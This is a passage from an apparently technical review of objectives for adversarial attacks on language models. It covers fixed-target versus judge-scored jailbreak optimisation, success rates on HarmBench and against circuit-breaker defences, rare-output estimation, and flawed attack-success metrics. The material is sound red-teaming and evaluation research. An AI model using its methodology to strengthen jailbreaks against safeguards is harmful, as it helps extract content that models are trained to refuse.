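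| Relaxed one-hot vectors, with a penalty that favours zeros | 63.4% |
| The same vectors after conversion to real tokens | 0% |

These replies came from real inputs, so real inputs that produce them exist. But the relaxed search found solutions that real tokens could not match.

Continuous inputs are much more powerful than tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that a small language model could reconstruct a text of 7,168 tokens from 16 trained input vectors. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are only $10^{80}$ sequences of 16 tokens, far too few to give every possible text of 7,168 tokens its own input. An attack that can use any input vectors can therefore succeed where no short text would.

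The other way is to keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient to guess which replacement would help. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at one position. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

$$L(x_{a \to b}) - L(x) \approx g_b - g_a.$$

This is the linear approximation behind the image attacks, but replacing a token moves the input the whole distance from one embedding to another. The approximation's error grows roughly with the square of that distance. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) includes an error term of the same form when it compares a token's log-probability under two prompts with the same meaning.

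Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and the loss is $(u-1)^2$ for a token at $u$. The slope at 0 is −2. For a token at 0.5, the gradient predicts a fall of 1, and the loss falls by 0.75. For a token at 4, it predicts a fall of 8, but the loss rises by 8. Choosing between these two tokens by the gradient would therefore select the one that increases the loss.

*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes this kind of failure in a search for pairs of tokens with a chosen similarity inside a model. It reports that, in the model's earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss, which the researchers compared to taking steps that are too large. They excluded the tokens with the most extreme gradients and rejected any replacement that did not lower the loss enough. *GlitchMiner*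 (2024), which searches for tokens that models handle badly, similarly notes that the approximation is most accurate for tokens close to the current one.

Most searches therefore use the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. According to *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), the gradient "approximately ranks token swaps". The search then computes the true loss for some of these swaps and keeps the best one.

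The shortlist's benefit varies. *P(Yes)* (2026) tests gradients in searches over candidate answers that a language model scores. Changes chosen by gradient beat random changes for some combinations of model and problem set but did worse for others, and the gradient-guided search took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. The best search over real answers beat gradient ascent on relaxed ones in all four comparisons, though these counted the number of answers checked rather than total computation.

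Discrete search works on harmless targets. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, found an input that made a chat model always reply with a certain string of random numbers, which it had never done before. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that adding prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model output the true next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. The paper also warns that a high cross-entropy does not prove that an output is unreachable. The starting loss is measured on one input, and the search may find another with a much lower loss.

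For one fixed response, the logarithm matters less in this kind of search than in gradient descent. Taking the logarithm multiplies $g$ by a positive number, which doesn't change the order of the estimates $g_b - g_a$, so the probability and its logarithm give the same shortlist. They also agree on which candidate is best. In exact arithmetic, a search that uses only the shortlist and the best candidate would therefore visit the same inputs with either objective. The logarithm then mainly keeps a probability like $10^{-40}$ from rounding to zero.

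### Several prompts, models or random draws

An attacker may want one added text to work with several prompts, or one altered image to fool several networks. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the probabilities of the output the attacker wants in the $N$ cases. The attacker can raise either the average probability or the average log-probability.

Because the logarithm divides the gradient of each $p_i$ by $p_i$, the gradients of the two objectives generally point in different directions when there is more than one case. Suppose $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.001$, and a small change to the input lowers $\ln p_1$ at a rate of 0.1 and raises $\ln p_2$ at a rate of 1. The average log-probability rises at a rate of 0.45, but the average probability falls at a rate of about 0.045. For the same reason, the two objectives can produce different sign steps or different shortlists of tokens.

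The better objective depends on what counts as success. Suppose one input gives the wanted output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 in two cases, and another gives it a probability of 0.3 in both. If the attacker samples once in each case and counts the successes, the first input gives 0.901 successes on average and the second 0.6, so the average probability is the right objective. If both cases must succeed and the samples are independent, the chances are 0.0009 and 0.09. The sum of logarithms is then the right objective, because it is the logarithm of that joint probability. It is also the right objective for a fixed response, because every token has to be right.

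The sum of logarithms is most sensitive to the lowest probability, but the other probabilities also affect it. For example, probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 have a higher sum of logarithms than 0.2 and 0.2, even though 0.05 is only a quarter of 0.2.

Sometimes several networks, or several random runs of one network, produce a single answer between them. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, built ensembles that average the probabilities of several classifiers, each with its own parameters. In their main method, they trained the whole ensemble adversarially as a single model, using attacks that raise the cross-entropy of that average. The alternative is to average the cross-entropies of the individual members, which is a different objective. Jensen's inequality relates the two:

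$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\right) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(-\ln p_i\right)$$

The two sides are equal only if all the $p_i$ are the same. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 3.51. One extremely unlikely term can make the right side arbitrarily large, but with two terms it can raise the left side by at most $\ln 2$.

The right side is an upper bound on the left, so to lower the left side, one can safely lower the right. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use this argument to justify their training method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their classifier runs a network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the network's most common label. They train the network by minimising its average cross-entropy on noisy images.

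An untargeted attacker wants to raise the left side, but raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that. Here is an example with two classes and three random draws of noise, where the probabilities are those of the correct class.

| Probabilities in the three draws | Average | $-\ln$ of the average | Average of $-\ln$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.68 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

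An attacker who maximizes the average of the negative logarithms chooses the first input, because the network is badly wrong in one draw. But the network is right in the other two draws, so the smoothed classifier still returns the correct label, whether it averages or takes a vote. An attacker who maximizes the negative logarithm of the average correctly chooses the second input.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They write that the average of the logarithms leads to an input that fools the underlying network even after noise is added, while the logarithm of the average attacks the smoothed classifier itself. They note that Cohen and colleagues had tried the first approach and found it ineffective.

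The correct objective is harder to estimate. An attacker can average over only a limited number of draws, and the logarithm of that average is biased, again because of Jensen's inequality. Däubener and Fischer point out that the gradient of the cross-entropy of an averaged prediction is not the average of the gradients from single draws. The two would be equal for a linear loss. With one draw, the two objectives are identical, and the attack by Salman and colleagues was weaker than ordinary PGD on the underlying network. It grew stronger with more draws, up to about 128.

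Dropping the logarithm would remove the bias, because the average of the probability gradients is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average probability. Salman and colleagues tried an unbiased method that needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. It was quite weak, which they attributed to the high variance of its estimates. Their strongest attacks used the logarithm despite the bias.

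## A fixed response and the behaviour it stands for

People who attack a language model usually want a kind of behaviour rather than one exact text. They may want a false answer, or help with a request that the model should refuse, and a great many texts would satisfy them. The fixed response stands in for all of these texts and has the advantage that its probability is easy to compute.

Let $E$ be the set of responses that show the behaviour. The probability that the model shows it is the sum

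$$P(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} P(y \mid x),$$

which has far too many terms to add up. If the fixed response $y^*$ belongs to $E$, its probability is the probability of the behaviour times the share of $y^*$ within it. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln P(y^* \mid x) = -\ln P(E \mid x) - \ln P(y^* \mid E, x).$$

The last term is never negative, so the attacker's loss is an upper bound on $-\ln P(E \mid x)$. A low loss therefore guarantees that the behaviour is likely. At a total loss of 0.5, for example, the model shows the behaviour at least 60% of the time under random sampling.

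A high loss on $y^*$ does not mean that the behaviour is unlikely. If an input makes the model show the behaviour half the time, in a million equally likely wordings, each wording has a loss of 14.5, of which 13.8 comes from the choice of wording. Another input might produce the behaviour with a probability of only 0.01 but give $y^*$ half of that probability. Its loss is only 5.3, so an attacker who compares losses would choose the input that works 1% of the time over the one that works 50% of the time.

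### When the target is only an opening

Attackers often fix only the first words of the response, typically a phrase that agrees to the request, and leave the rest to the model. Let $A$ be the event that the response starts with this opening. The probability of the behaviour splits into two parts:

$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A)$$

All of these probabilities depend on the input, but the loss, $-\ln P(A)$, does not include the two conditional probabilities. The table compares two inputs.

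| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A)$ | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| $P(E \mid A)$ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $P(E \mid \text{not } A)$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss, $-\ln P(A)$ | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| $P(E)$ | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Input 1 has a much lower loss, but input 2 produces the behaviour 13 times as often. The loss is also no longer an upper bound on $-\ln P(E)$, which is 3.5 for input 1 and so exceeds its loss. The bound fails because a response can begin with the opening and never show the behaviour.

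Differentiating the formula shows when it helps to make the opening more likely:

$$\nabla P(E) = \big[P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)\big]\nabla P(A) + P(A)\,\nabla P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,\nabla P(E \mid \text{not } A)$$

The attack follows $\nabla P(A)$, which contributes to $\nabla P(E)$ only in proportion to the bracketed term. For input 2 that term is 0.1, so raising $P(A)$ from 0.01 to 0.60 with the conditional probabilities unchanged would raise $P(E)$ only from 0.40 to 0.46. The opening is a good target if a model nearly always fulfils a request after agreeing to it and seldom fulfils it otherwise.

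Real models break this pattern in both directions. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show an input that gave the wanted opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, but the model then completed the response harmlessly. They also saw models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway. They call the loss inconsistent, a term from Tramèr and colleagues' work on image defences, because lowering it doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger.

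### The same opening in different models

The loss on an opening phrase also depends on a model's usual style. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Position*, a paper on the reliability of safety evaluations. They used a harmless request for a blog post about a software library, with a typical agreeing phrase as the target. On a range of models, they computed the phrase's average loss per token and the loss on its first token alone.

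The loss on the phrase differed greatly between models, so the phrase was not equally natural for all of them. Several models with extra safety training gave it an extremely high loss, even though there was nothing to refuse. Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because the safety training had used similar phrases as examples of what to avoid.

A difference in style can make one model look safer than another. Suppose two models both show a behaviour with probability 0.2 on some input. The first begins half of these responses with the standard opening, the second begins one in a thousand that way, and neither uses the opening for anything else. The losses are 2.3 and 8.5. An attack that minimises this loss has to reduce it much more on the second model, so a tester who stops early may report that the second model is more robust.

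A defence can widen this gap if its developers train it on the target texts that testers later use. Beyer and colleagues cite a model trained on a benchmark's target texts to withstand attacks. It held up fairly well against other attacks that used the same texts but remained vulnerable to one that relied much less on them.

Even an invisible difference in the target can affect how often an attack succeeds. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, starts every reply with a blank token that isn't visible when the reply is displayed. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the target, an attack succeeded on 63% of 100 requests. When they included it and ran the same number of steps, the attack succeeded on 91%, and the loss was less than half as large. Without the token, the search had to make the model skip a token that it almost always produces, which has nothing to do with the behaviour.

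### Making the behaviour the objective

An attacker could avoid the choice of target by maximising the probability of the behaviour directly. This requires a judge, usually another language model, that gives each response $y$ a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1. Geisler and colleagues maximise the expected score over the model's own responses:

$$V(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

If $R(y)$ is the true probability that $y$ shows the behaviour, then $V(x)$ is exactly $P(E \mid x)$.

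The gradient brings the logarithm back. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \ln P$, and assuming the judge's score for a given response doesn't change with the input,

$$\nabla V(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \ln P(y \mid x).$$

This is an average over responses, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling responses from the model and having the judge score them. The method is called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning, where it usually adjusts a model's weights. Here it changes the input and leaves the weights fixed.

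If the judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, dividing by $P(E \mid x)$ shows how the new objective is related to the old one:

$$\nabla \ln P(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} P(y \mid E, x)\,\nabla \ln P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average of fixed-response gradients, weighted by each response's share of the behaviour. An attack on one fixed response keeps only one term and gives it all the weight. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) makes a similar connection using a distribution that weights each response by both its likelihood and its harmfulness.

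In practice, Geisler and colleagues compare each response's score with the average score of the other responses in the sample, which reduces the noise in the estimate. The search then makes responses that score above this average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The fixed target is the special case in which the sample always consists of the same response with a score of 1.

They compared the two objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse. They used two search methods, one that keeps real tokens throughout and one that works on relaxed one-hot vectors. The table gives the share of requests for which HarmBench's judge counted the final response as a success.

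| Model | Real tokens, fixed opening | Real tokens, expected score | Relaxed, fixed opening | Relaxed, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The expected score gave the higher rate in all ten comparisons, but the gain varied widely. On Llama 3 8B with real tokens, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.73. On Llama 2 7B with the relaxed search, it rose from 0.17 to 0.22, a difference of ten requests. If the two rates came from independent samples of 200 requests, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.04, so a gain of 0.05 could be due to chance. The gain of 0.38 on Llama 3 is about eight standard errors.

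All five models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to newer models.

Some of the gain may also come from changes other than the objective. Geisler and colleagues kept the base attacks' settings, but in the search over real tokens they added a rule for accepting candidates and returned the best input found instead of the last one. That search also used the same judge for guidance and final scoring, so it could raise the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The relaxed search used a different judge for guidance, and its average gain was 0.16 compared with 0.25. This is only weak evidence that sharing the judge mattered, because the two searches differ in many other ways.

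The choice of objective can also change how strong a defence appears. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained with a defence called circuit breaking, attacks using the standard opening succeeded on 2% of requests, while attacks using the expected score succeeded on 23%. Geisler and colleagues also tried a fixed opening chosen to suit the model, which reached 14%, so a better target can recover part of the difference without any sampling.

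### Search direction and selection

Geisler and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to test separately how much the objective matters for proposing token swaps and for choosing among them. The gradient of the fixed opening was good enough for proposing swaps, provided the best one was chosen by expected score. With that selection rule, even random proposals did much better than the original attack. Using the gradient of the expected score with the original selection rule also helped.

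They suggest that the proposals matter less because each step considers a large and varied set of candidates. Whichever gradient produced the set, it is likely to include some inputs that make the behaviour more probable, and the selection rule then has to select them. For inputs 1 and 2 above, selecting by the opening's loss would discard the better input.

In one run on Llama 3, the two objectives diverged. The loss on the fixed opening fell during the first steps, until the model's greedy response began to show the behaviour. The loss then rose, as did the judge's scores for randomly sampled responses. The opening never became very likely.

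### The flat region returns as noise

The new objective has a serious weakness, because the attacker cannot compute $P(E \mid x)$ and has to estimate it from samples. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The chance that 100 sampled responses include at least one example is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{100} \approx 0.01.$$

In the other 99% of cases, every score is zero, and so is the estimated gradient. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because the estimate of $P(E \mid x)$ is also zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

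With $n$ samples and a probability of $p$, the standard error of the estimate, relative to $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 150 samples when $p$ is 0.4 and about a million when $p$ is $10^{-4}$. The search would have to repeat this for every input it compares.

The failed responses contain a little information, since making them less likely makes the behaviour more likely. Averaged over all failures, the gradient of $\ln P(y \mid x)$ equals

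$$-\frac{\nabla P(E \mid x)}{1 - P(E \mid x)}.$$

At $P(E \mid x) = 10^{-4}$, $\nabla P(E \mid x)$ is about 10,000 times smaller than $\nabla \ln P(E \mid x)$. The gradients of individual responses are not small and point in many different directions, so a sample of ordinary size is too noisy to show the signal. Judges add to the difficulty. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a near miss scored almost nothing.

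A fixed response has none of these problems, because the attacker can compute its loss exactly. The attacker therefore has to choose between an exact gradient for the fixed response and a noisy gradient for the behaviour it stands for.

Geisler and colleagues combine the two by keeping the fixed opening in every sample and adding responses from the model as the search goes on. This biases the estimate, which no longer reflects what the model would produce by chance, but it gives the search something to make more likely before the first success. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, adding one random response to the fixed opening raised the success rate only from 0.35 to 0.36. Also including a successful response, once the search had found one, raised it to 0.56, and including the greedy response as well raised it to 0.73.

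### Estimating rare outputs

The same difficulty arises for developers who want to know how often a model will do something very rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version: how often the model's most probable next token is a particular target token when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This probability differs from $P(E \mid x)$ because only the input is random and each input has a certain output, but the statistical problem is the same. If the probability is far below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

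They tested small models with one, two and four layers on tokens whose probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and about 4.3 billion random inputs supplied the reference values. One group of methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common and corrects for the change:

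$$P(\text{target}) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{target at } x]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution. If the target appears 10,000 times as often under $q$, each appearance counts for roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton built their versions of $q$ from gradients of the target's logit and adapted one from an attack on language models.

The other methods work without finding an input that produces the target. They record the model's internal values or logits on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them and extrapolate to the rare region. The simplest uses the target's margin, which can be measured even when the model produces a different output, so every sample contributes to the estimate. Wu and Hilton fitted a bell curve to the margins and estimated how often they would reach zero. This did barely better than always guessing the same number,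 presumably because a curve fitted to typical margins is unreliable far out in the tail. A more elaborate method splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. It did better, but importance sampling was the most accurate overall.

Importance sampling depends on finding examples, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the hash's frequency is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

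Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and targets. They report that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no example. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method uses the margin as a ladder. If $s$ is the margin and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ are increasing levels, then, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

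$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The method splits an event with a probability of one in a million into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each level, it discards the internal states below that level, copies the others and varies the copies before moving to the next level. The variations follow a fitted distribution of internal states, so the quality of that fit limits the accuracy of the answer.

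The best estimator depends on how errors are weighted. The ladder method beat the recombination method at all three model sizes when Parulekar and Liu measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where estimates ten times too high and ten times too low count equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe may prefer that bias.

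Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) on a problem much closer to the attacker's, the probability that repeated sampling from one fixed input produces a harmful response. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from the altered model and reweight the results. They need far fewer samples than with plain sampling. With $Q$ for the altered model, the formula is

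$$P(E \mid x) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \in E].$$

Attacking a fixed response amounts to using a $Q$ that always returns $y^*$. Every sample then gives the same estimate, $P(y^* \mid x)$, with no noise. This estimate is too low, because the formula is valid only if $Q$ can produce every response in $E$ that the original model can. It is the bound from the start of the section, and a more varied set of targets could narrow the gap by covering more of $E$.

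### Attempts and success rates

An attack's success rate is also an estimate, and its meaning depends on how the researchers counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability. They cite a published comparison in which a method that only varied the sampling settings succeeded at a rate of 0.89 and a gradient-based search at 0.31. For the sampling method, the researchers generated 392 responses per request and judged the one a scoring model ranked highest. For the gradient-based search, they judged a single response.

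If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

At $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is 0.98, so a method that almost always fails can look almost perfect.

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict the result either. If 20% of requests always succeed and the others never do, the success rate is 0.2 for any number of attempts. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate is 0.2 for one attempt but more than 0.999 for 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 0.2 under most sampling settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random, because the added randomness raised many requests' chance of success from almost none to a small one.

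They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack and sampled 50 responses to each under a very random setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model. The two figures come from different judges, so the gap is uncertain, but repeated sampling is clearly a strong baseline.

The number of attempts can change which objective an attacker should use. For one request, the best input is the same for any number of attempts, because the chance of at least one success rises with $p$. When one input has to serve two requests, the best input can depend on the number of attempts. For example, input A might have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0 on the two requests, and input B 0.1 on each. With one attempt per request, the expected number of requests that succeed is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for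 B. With 50 attempts per request, the expected number that succeed at least once is 1.0 for A and 1.99 for B.

### Errors by the judge

Automated judges make two kinds of mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

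Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The systems are equally safe, so the gap in measured rates comes from the judge's errors, which its overall accuracy does not reveal.

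False successes also accumulate over attempts. If a model never shows the behaviour but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successes, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one recorded success. An attack that maximises the judge's score has the same problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of $10^{-4}$, and the judge recognises it every time but also counts 1% of other responses as successes. About 99% of the responses that the attack tries to make more likely are then ones the judge has miscounted.

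Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million responses from 10 attacks and 25 models. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. At least one judge therefore makes errors that depend on the attack or the model, but the comparison does not show which judge.

Human review can overturn a finding. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 requests. With an automated judge, the models gave safe responses to 87.5% and 78.9% of the requests, a significant difference ($p \approx 0.004$). With human reviewers, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant ($p \approx 0.38$). The calculation is approximate because Beyer and colleagues had to read some of the original figures off a graph.

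Small test sets add sampling error. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, which is wide enough to hide many of the differences papers report between methods.

### What counts as the behaviour

Estimating $P(E \mid x)$ requires deciding which responses belong to $E$, and researchers often leave this vague. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had labelled as violations of a company's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate even if its answers are acceptable.

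In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition matters. They ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests for each, and evaluated the responses in three ways. The simplest check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scored responses for risk, and a language model judged them against written criteria that required a specific and convincing answer.

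Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time by the refusal check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the written criteria. They ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor answers it. An attacker who minimises the loss of an agreeing phrase faces a similar risk, because a model can produce the phrase without giving a useful answer.

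The number of attempts changed the ranking too. In the original set-up, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% on one model and an attack based on a fictional scenario scored 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both attacks at most five responses, which was more than before for the fictional scenario and fewer for rewriting. Rewriting then scored 16% and the fictional scenario 66%. Part of this reversal may come from the structure of the rewriting search, because the change also reduced its starting points from five to one.

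In a last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 7B 100 times at an ordinary sampling temperature. The model gave at least one successful response to 100% of the requests by the refusal check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the written criteria. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The figure from an informal reading by hand was about 42%, close to the 50% from the written criteria. With only 50 requests, a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. They claim no statistical significance for their comparisons.
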